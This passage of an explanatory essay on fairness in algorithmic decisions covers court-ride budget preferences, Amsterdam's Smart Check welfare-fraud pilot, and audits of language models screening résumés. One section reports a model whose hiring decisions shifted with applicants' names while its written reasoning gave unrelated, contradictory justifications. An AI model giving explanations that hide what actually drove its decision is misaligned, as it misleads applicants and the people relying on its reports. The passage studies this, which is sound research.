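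People's priorities also changed with the setting. When fairness conflicted with protecting the privacy of people in the training data, 76 per cent put fairness first in hiring, but 60 per cent put privacy first in mortgages. So the weight people choose for court rides is a poor guide to the weight they would want in lending or bail.

Asking people to choose repeatedly between two options can produce more precise weights. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that this method assumes people pick whichever option has the higher utility for them, so their choices reveal how much each feature matters. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), each respondent chooses eight times between two hiring systems. The systems wrongly reject 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants and also differ in other ways, such as whether a human makes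 the final decision. If people were equally likely to pick a system that has a human decide and wrongly rejects 20 per cent as one that has no human and wrongly rejects 10 per cent, human involvement would be worth ten percentage points of error to them. The same method, applied to rides, could find the compromises that the five options left out.

### Whose preferences count

Even if preferences are measured perfectly, someone has to decide whose to use. Clients, taxpayers, courts and victims waiting for a trial all have an interest in the ride programme. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the preferences of a policymaker, who may consult whichever stakeholders seem relevant. Their method therefore doesn't settle the most contentious choice, which is whose preferences should count. A public defender might care only about clients, while a county board might give more weight to cost.

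The answers then have to be combined. Suppose 40 per cent of respondents want to spend $2 per Black client, 25 per cent want $5 and 35 per cent want $6.50. The most popular choice is $2, the median is $5 and the average is about $4.30, which nobody chose. If everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, the median would win a vote against any other amount, which is a reason to use it. But with several groups and several kinds of outcome, there may be no option that beats all the others.

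Economists often combine people's interests with a social welfare function, a formula that scores a policy by how well everyone fares under it. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses formulas in which one number determines whether the score adds up everyone's gains or depends mostly on the worst-off, and a set of weights determines how much each person counts. In the small example, adding up the two groups' attendance rates would favor the policy with the most appearances, while looking only at the worse-off group's rate would favor giving both groups equal numbers of rides. Somebody still has to choose the number and the weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) calls equity "inherently a subjective notion" that requires value judgements.

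A more serious worry is that a majority could choose an objective that denies a minority what it is owed. This problem did not arise in the ride survey, where most respondents favoured spending more on Black clients. But if the same method had set the objective of a sentencing tool from the answers that Bosri and colleagues collected, that objective might have allowed strong favouritism. Majority approval would not justify giving a defendant a longer sentence for belonging to the wrong group. This is the best argument for keeping some constraints, which could go into the linear program as fixed limits, such as a minimum of $4 per client in every group. The elicited utility would then guide only the choices those limits leave open.

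Card and Smith would probably resist treating survey answers as the objective. They regard any choice of values as "inherently contested and political", and they want designers to hear many perspectives to understand the disagreement rather than to calculate an answer from them. That is sound advice about who should have the final say, but the county must still divide the money, and stating λ at least gives critics a number to dispute.

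Separate cut-offs by race could also face the same legal limits as in admissions and lending, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest officials could consider neighbourhood or income instead. This would work fairly well for rides, because distance causes the gap.

### Learning whether rides work

The trade-off depends on causal estimates of how much rides raise attendance. If a ride brought only half of would-be absentees to court, equal spending in the small example would reduce appearances by 12.5 instead of 25, and a policymaker with λ at 5 would switch from the compromise to full equality. The conflict could even disappear. Suppose rides helped distant clients more because they have the most trouble getting to court, raising attendance by 5 percentage points for clients whose rides cost $10, 10 points for $20 rides and 25 points for $30 rides. The policy with the most appearances would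 then spend the entire budget on Black clients.

The assumption that everyone given a ride attends is doubtful. *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failure to Appear in Criminal Court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in Seattle that gave public defenders' clients a transit card with $15 of credit or two to three months of free travel. The trial found little evidence of an effect, though the pandemic ended it too early for a firm conclusion. Free buses may also help less than a car to the door. In 2020, Greiner and Stubenberg registered a pilot trial of rideshare offers at two Massachusetts courthouses (*Ride Sharing App FTA Study*). A trial of this kind would provide the evidence the method needs.

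Adding a preference for equal spending doesn't make that evidence harder to collect, at least by the guarantees that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove. Suppose there are m types of client and k possible actions. To get within ε of the best achievable utility with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

n ≥ 16σ² (mk/ε²) ln(4mk/δ) ln(2m/δ)

clients, where σ measures the randomness of outcomes. The weight λ does not appear. The office knows what each ride costs, so it can calculate the spending gap of any policy exactly, and only the effects of rides are uncertain. The same reasoning would not cover a preference for equal attendance rates, because these depend on the unknown effects.

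The number the formula gives is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be very large. With 100 types of client, two actions, and both ε and δ at 0.05, it is about 26 million. Assuming that effects follow a simple statistical model greatly reduces the number required, and parity again adds nothing to it.

An office can also learn as it goes, giving more of the kinds of help that seem to work while still trying the others. In simulations with 1,000 clients and $5,000, this produced better results during the trial than assigning help at random. One such method spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the overall average of $5, and adding a mild preference for equality narrowed the gap to $2.21. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues exaggerated the conflict on purpose. In the earlier version, they explain that they lowered attendance without help from around 90 per cent to 51 per cent overall and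 set it at 71 per cent for Vietnamese clients, who therefore had less to gain from a ride.

Card and Smith doubt that learning by experiment suits most social policy, because it needs a stable environment, few possible actions, a clear measure of success and a lot of data. Rides to court meet these conditions better than most programmes, except perhaps for the data. Randomising also seems easier to defend when the budget can't cover everyone, since some clients will go without a ride anyway.

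## Welfare fraud checks in Amsterdam: a corrected model in live use

In 2023, Amsterdam tried out a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. When the city had tested the model on past applications, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The city corrected the model until this difference almost disappeared. With new applicants, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men. The city then abandoned the project.

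*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in actual use. Amsterdam allowed one by giving its code to an investigative newsroom and running the journalists' tests on confidential records, returning only totals for each group. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

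### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally looks over each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first look, flag fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications.

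The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. These contributions don't show whether an input is a proxy for nationality. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

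The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

### Which mistakes to equalise

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

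| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

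The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also easier to calculate, because an auditor needs to follow up only flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

Equal shares don't protect honest applicants equally, however. If a proportion p of a group's applications is worth investigating, then

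false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that p was 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for others. Even if the false positive shares were equal, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still be about 30 per cent more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant whose application was also in order.

### Reweighting the past

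To correct the model, the city gave some past cases more influence in training than others, a method called reweighting. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. A case from group s with outcome y receives the weight

P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y).

Suppose the training data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and investigators judged 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating.

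| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western: cases and weight | 200, weight 1.25 | 300, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western: cases and weight | 300, weight 0.83 | 200, weight 1.25 |

Each of the four sets now counts as 250 cases, so nationality and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. A model trained on this data without nationality as an input relies less on features that distinguished non-Western applicants, such as a long list of addresses.

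Amsterdam's weights ran in the same directions, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the standard formula pushes a model towards demographic parity, and the city had chosen equal false positive shares as its measure. Only testing could therefore show whether the correction was the right size.

As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in false discovery rates and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing one kind of bias always increases another if groups differ in their true rates. Mathematical results like those about COMPAS rule out equality on every measure at once, but several gaps can still shrink together. If the first model had flagged fewer honest non-Dutch applicants, three of the four gaps in the table would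 have narrowed.

Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another without changing overall accuracy. In simulations based on medical screening, Ionescu and colleagues found that when a minority had the higher rate of illness, reweighting made the model miss another 6 per cent of that group's cases. About three quarters of the improvement in equality came from this harm. In welfare checks, being missed spares an applicant an investigation, so the people at risk are instead honest members of the group with fewer recorded errors, whose scores rise. Those higher scores might be a fair correction if caseworkers had labelled non-Dutch applicants too harshly in the past, but they would be a new mistake if the labels were accurate.

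### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July. When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it deserved investigation. A second officer investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

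Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. In internal tests it had been 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, but in live use it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

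This comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. According to the account published by the Pulitzer Center, however, a human reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

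A low threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7 per cent of new applications were, and the two sets were otherwise alike. By Bayes' rule, the real odds that an application was worth investigating would be the odds implied by its score multiplied by 7/93. A score of 0.56 would then mean a probability of about 9 per cent, and the city would have had to raise the threshold to 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance. Caseworkers miss some cases, so the true proportion may be well above 7 per cent, but with any proportion below half the scores would still be too high. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

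The new bias was harder to fix. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

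### Why parity did not last

The pilot establishes that equal false positive shares on past applications did not predict equal shares on new ones. It doesn't establish why.

A change in the proportion of applications worth investigating can't fully explain the pilot's result. In the earlier data, equal shares meant that honest non-Dutch applicants had a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones. If the proportion had fallen to the same low level in both groups while those risks stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would again have been wrongly flagged more often, but in the pilot Dutch applicants were.

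A change in who applied could produce that result. Suppose the corrected model flags everyone with many past addresses or an irregular income, and nobody has both. Among honest applicants in the old data, 20 per cent of non-Dutch people have many addresses and 10 per cent have irregular incomes. For Dutch people these rates are reversed, so the model wrongly flags 30 per cent of each group. If only 12 per cent of honest non-Dutch applicants in the next intake have many addresses and the other rates stay the same, the model wrongly flags 22 per cent of honest non-Dutch applicants and 30 per cent of honest Dutch applicants. The correction made by reweighting is fixed when training ends, like the bank's bonus in the loan example, so it becomes too large if the gap it was meant to close shrinks.

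Chance may have contributed too. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of them, it would have wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of the women. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the same relative gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

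Alternatively, the staff who checked the flags may have judged some groups more leniently than others. Before the pilot, the city had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern that appeared in the pilot. Totals for each group can't show whether the bias came from the model's selections or from the staff's verdicts on them. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, although Lighthouse Reports found the differences too small to change the conclusions.

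Testing for more kinds of bias makes the problem of small samples worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women. Suppose four groups are equally large, and the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of Dutch men and non-Dutch women but 20 per cent of Dutch women and non-Dutch men. The rate of wrong flags is 15 per cent for men, for women, for Dutch applicants and for non-Dutch applicants. Dividing the pilot's applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and age under 40 would give 16 groups averaging 100 people, and a rate of 15 per cent in a group of 100 has a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way.

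### Was "investigation-worthy" the right target?

The label covered paperwork errors as well as deliberate fraud, and it depended on staff judgement. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for its developers, warns that a model may represent fraudulent behaviour poorly because nobody can observe it directly. As with COMPAS, the result of the value-of-information test for Smart Check's objective depends on what is taken as the essential feature. The objective passes if that feature is the label itself. It would fail if the feature is a real error in the application and staff applied the label too readily to non-Dutch applicants, because nationality would then help predict the label.

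Settling this would require a measure of error that does not depend on whom staff already suspected. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out how far bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also have provided better training data for Smart Check.

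The city considered the harm of needless investigations when it chose a fairness measure, but that measure concerns how the harm is distributed, while the threshold determines how much harm there is. Like the bank's threshold for loans, it also implies a value for each kind of outcome. With accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 is right if a needless investigation does 1.27 times as much harm as a justified one does good. If a score of 0.56 meant a 9 per cent chance that an investigation would be justified, the threshold would be right only if the harm were about a tenth of the benefit. A mismatch between the training data and real applicants can therefore change the value placed on people's time and privacy without anyone deciding to change it. The Algorithm Register entry describes investigations as "annoying" but does not quantify the harm.

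One of the city's aims was to prevent errors, since people who receive money by mistake may have to pay it back. Officials predicted that Smart Check would save up to 125 residents a year from debt collection. But the model could trigger only further scrutiny. The city's handbook recommends looking for more helpful responses when a model's results lead to punishment. If a flag had led to a phone call offering help with the form, a mistaken flag would have taken up a few minutes of the applicant's time, and unequal error rates would have mattered much less. De Zwart proposed a different aim, finding people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

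An algorithm meant to help people can still carry risks. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits office has used one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). National auditors found in 2025 that the office's abuse investigators could read the advisers' notes.

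### Objections to the project itself

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project most strongly. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but they still rejected the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They considered it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention its call to end the experiment.

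The 3 per cent figure is not enough to show whether the model was disproportionate, because caseworkers already screened every applicant and the city hoped to investigate fewer people. The council's objection about rights is harder to answer, because equal error rates or a better target variable will not satisfy someone who thinks the state should not use other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. De Zwart held a similar view, and said the city had pursued "a bad idea" while following all the usual advice on responsible AI.

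Others have since taken the same position. Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, according to Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients' attitudes, which found that a right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome people's basic opposition to its use in welfare decisions.

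### The case for having tried

De Koning thought the experiment worthwhile because the city was prepared to find out that the model did not work. He doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it, since its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in those benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. It resigned over the affair in 2021.

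Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated but did not think this justified the new one. Fairer selection also would not have guaranteed fair treatment afterwards. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

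A month before Groot Wassink ended the project, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that giving up algorithms completely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned their use in checking parking payments and spotting debt problems early. But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. He thought starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been a mistake.

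## Language models that screen job applicants: when the objective is learned

Amsterdam could publish Smart Check's inputs, training label and threshold, so outsiders could argue about all three. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to screen job applications has much less to inspect, because nobody has written down the objective behind the model's decisions.

Language models acquire their behaviour in two main stages. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including whatever people have written about race, sex and work. Developers then train them to give answers that people like, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r that make their choices likely, usually through the formula

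P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

The reward model then serves as the utility in training. But it is a large neural network that has mostly learned from comparisons of everyday answers, not hiring decisions. Unlike with the hospital's formula for performance reviews, no one can look up how much weight it gives a degree or a name. So most researchers have studied the decisions instead.

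### Swapping names

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical applications under different names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this method to language models. Karvonen and Marks added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman to just over 100 real IT résumés, then asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

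In the simplest version, the instructions kept the interview rates of Black and white applicants within about 2 percentage points of each other in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description and the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

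It was hard to predict when a gap would appear. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The bias did not show in the written reasoning either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated ground that her skills from government IT work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the ground that his experience was mainly in government.

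*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, giving each 24,024 pairs of applications and no instruction against bias. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the applicant with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is roughly what economists have found among large American employers. No later model significantly favoured white names. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.7 points, GLM-5.1 by 1.6 and the older Llama-3.1-8B by 3.0, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. The study doesn't cover the strongest models available in December 2026.

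Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. Each model released since 2024 made different decisions within at least 547 pairs. This includes the models with no clear gap, where the differences in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be due to a particular name rather than the race it suggests.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. In every test, the estimates were 1 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions of the résumés than for the female versions, but the male versions also described the applicant in more stereotypically male terms, such as "technical lead" instead of "people manager". When the descriptions were identical,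 a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer could therefore find that a model recommends more women for interview but suggests paying them less.

### Editing race and gender out of the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and found the direction u that leads from one average to the other. Whenever the model read a new application, they moved each point v along this direction to the midpoint b between the two groups:

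v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the two groups averaged 1 and 3 along this direction, every applicant would have a value of 2 after the edit. The same edit was made for gender, at every layer.

Although the directions came from invented scenarios, the edit also worked on real résumés. It reduced the gaps in all four open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It still worked when the applicant's college was the only hint of their race. Before the edit, the models favoured people affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over people affiliated with Georgetown or Emory.

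The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also changed the models' interview rates. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but raising one group's rate to match another's moves the average by half the gap. Even if the racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, closing them this way would have raised the average by only 12 points, less than the actual rise of 13.5. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer might not notice if it checked only the gaps.

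This method requires access to the model's internal calculations. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have it.

### What reward models favour

Studies of the learned objective have mostly looked at language, not hiring. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to translate them into this variety. The models then picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when someone asked for their partner's phone PIN, but preferred an answer that revealed it when the question left out "is".

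All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, perhaps partly because the translations sounded awkward. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups in every reward model it tested, though the models that performed best overall tended to be fairer.

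These results don't show that a language model trained on such scores would discriminate in hiring. Only the difference between the scores for "interview" and "reject" affects the decision. If a reward model took two points off every answer about an applicant, the same answer would still score higher. The objective rewards discrimination only if the applicant's group changes the difference between the two scores.

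### Repairing the reward

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts a fairness constraint on the reward model itself. Its version of demographic parity requires the reward model to agree with people's choices between answers equally often in every group. This reduced Gemma-2-2b's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 on a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question lacks the necessary information. But the constraint takes people's choices as given. If those people favoured men in every group, a reward model that also favoured men could satisfy it.

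Choi and colleagues used the repaired reward to choose among answers, so their experiments don't show how a language model trained on it would behave. Such a model could keep biases from its earlier training. Developers usually penalise a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, to avoid damaging its other abilities. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy has

odds of "interview" after training = odds before × e^((r_interview − r_reject)/β).

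A perfectly fair reward can leave the earlier model's bias in place. Suppose the earlier model would interview a man with a certain résumé 60 per cent of the time and a woman with the same résumé 50 per cent of the time, which are odds of 1.5 and 1. Training on a fair reward might double both odds, to 3 and 2, so the new model would interview the man 75 per cent of the time and the woman 67 per cent. Choi and colleagues state a theorem that, apart from a small error, a model trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward. That seems too strong, because an ordinary reward that happened to favour women could cancel the earlier bias.

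In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two routes. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. One version of the training constrained the policy by penalising differences in the probability of each next word between the two prompts. Another repaired the reward by averaging an answer's score under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she" where necessary.

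Suppose the ordinary reward for "interview" is 0.3 higher than for "reject" when the applicant is a man, but 0.1 lower when the applicant is a woman with the same résumé. A model that maximises this reward would interview only the man. Under the averaged reward, "interview" scores 0.1 higher than "reject" for both applicants, so the model would interview both.

Two further versions penalised differences between the average rewards for the two prompts. Demir and colleagues compared all four versions with ordinary training. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but also increased its bias in yes-or-no decisions, such as those about loans. All four versions slowed this increase, but none prevented it.

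The constraint on words worked well for yes-or-no decisions but poorly for longer answers, which began alike and then diverged. Averaging the scores reduced stereotypes, but the model began adding unrequested paragraphs about people's demographic background, perhaps because these scored well under both prompts. The version that did best on longer answers compared the average rewards of the two sets of answers under the same prompt. No study appears to have compared the two approaches on job applications.

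### What a value-of-information test would require

To test a language model for value of information, an auditor would first have to decide what counts as its utility. An auditor who chose the reward model and declared relevant qualifications essential would then compare how much better "interview" scores than "reject" for equally qualified people from different groups. In the example with scores of 0.3 for men and −0.1 for women, gender has value because, with equal numbers of each, interviewing only the men earns an average of 0.15 per applicant, while interviewing everyone earns 0.10. Gender has no value under the averaged reward.

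The studies of reward models used publicly available ones, but an employer would rarely have access to the reward model behind a commercial system. Even if an employer could test that reward model and found it fair, the language model trained with it might still have its earlier biases.

Name swaps can't replace this test, because they don't show why a name matters. A model that favours Black applicants might reward race for its own sake, or it might treat race as evidence that an applicant overcame more obstacles to achieve the same record. The college that corrected grades for discrimination used race in the second way, and its utility was sound. The models' explanations can't show which reason applies, because they don't mention race.

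Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, offer a partial solution by stating which features are legitimate. They generated 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses vary with race and gender roughly as they do in the American population. They treated education and experience as legitimate and names and addresses as illegitimate, then estimated how much race and gender affected scores through each set of features. They tested several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 6 of 120 tests, opposite effects cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have found no disparity.

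In 49 of the 80 tests where the résumés didn't state or show the applicant's race or gender, Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect that bypassed all four features. A model can respond only to its input, so this effect may come from details of the names that the researchers lost when they grouped rare values into broader categories.

### Passing the name test with a bad criterion

Suppose a model rejects everyone with a year's gap in their employment. It passes every name-swap test, because changing the name on an application never changes its decision. But it disadvantages people who took parental leave, just as the employer who counted satisfied customers did. A model that ignored applicants' qualifications completely would also pass these tests.

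*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether models recognise the better candidate. It uses pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and up to three more. In other pairs, the candidates are equally qualified but differ in race or gender, and the right response is to decline to choose. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

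| Model | Chose the better candidate | Same, with real résumés as the starting point | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks fair if we consider only the last column, and Gao and colleagues also found no significant racial gap in its decisions. But it often missed the better candidate, usually by declining to choose, so its neutrality comes partly from not distinguishing between candidates at all. Gemma 3 12B had the opposite problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both tests, though they chose correctly in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs when the candidates differed by only one qualification.

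In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found the same problem in an audit of eight AI platforms. Several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that, among small open models, those better at ranking candidates didn't necessarily give more consistent results when the same qualifications were presented differently.

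Castleman and colleagues took the relevant qualifications from job advertisements, so their test shows whether a model applies the employer's criteria, not whether those criteria are fair.
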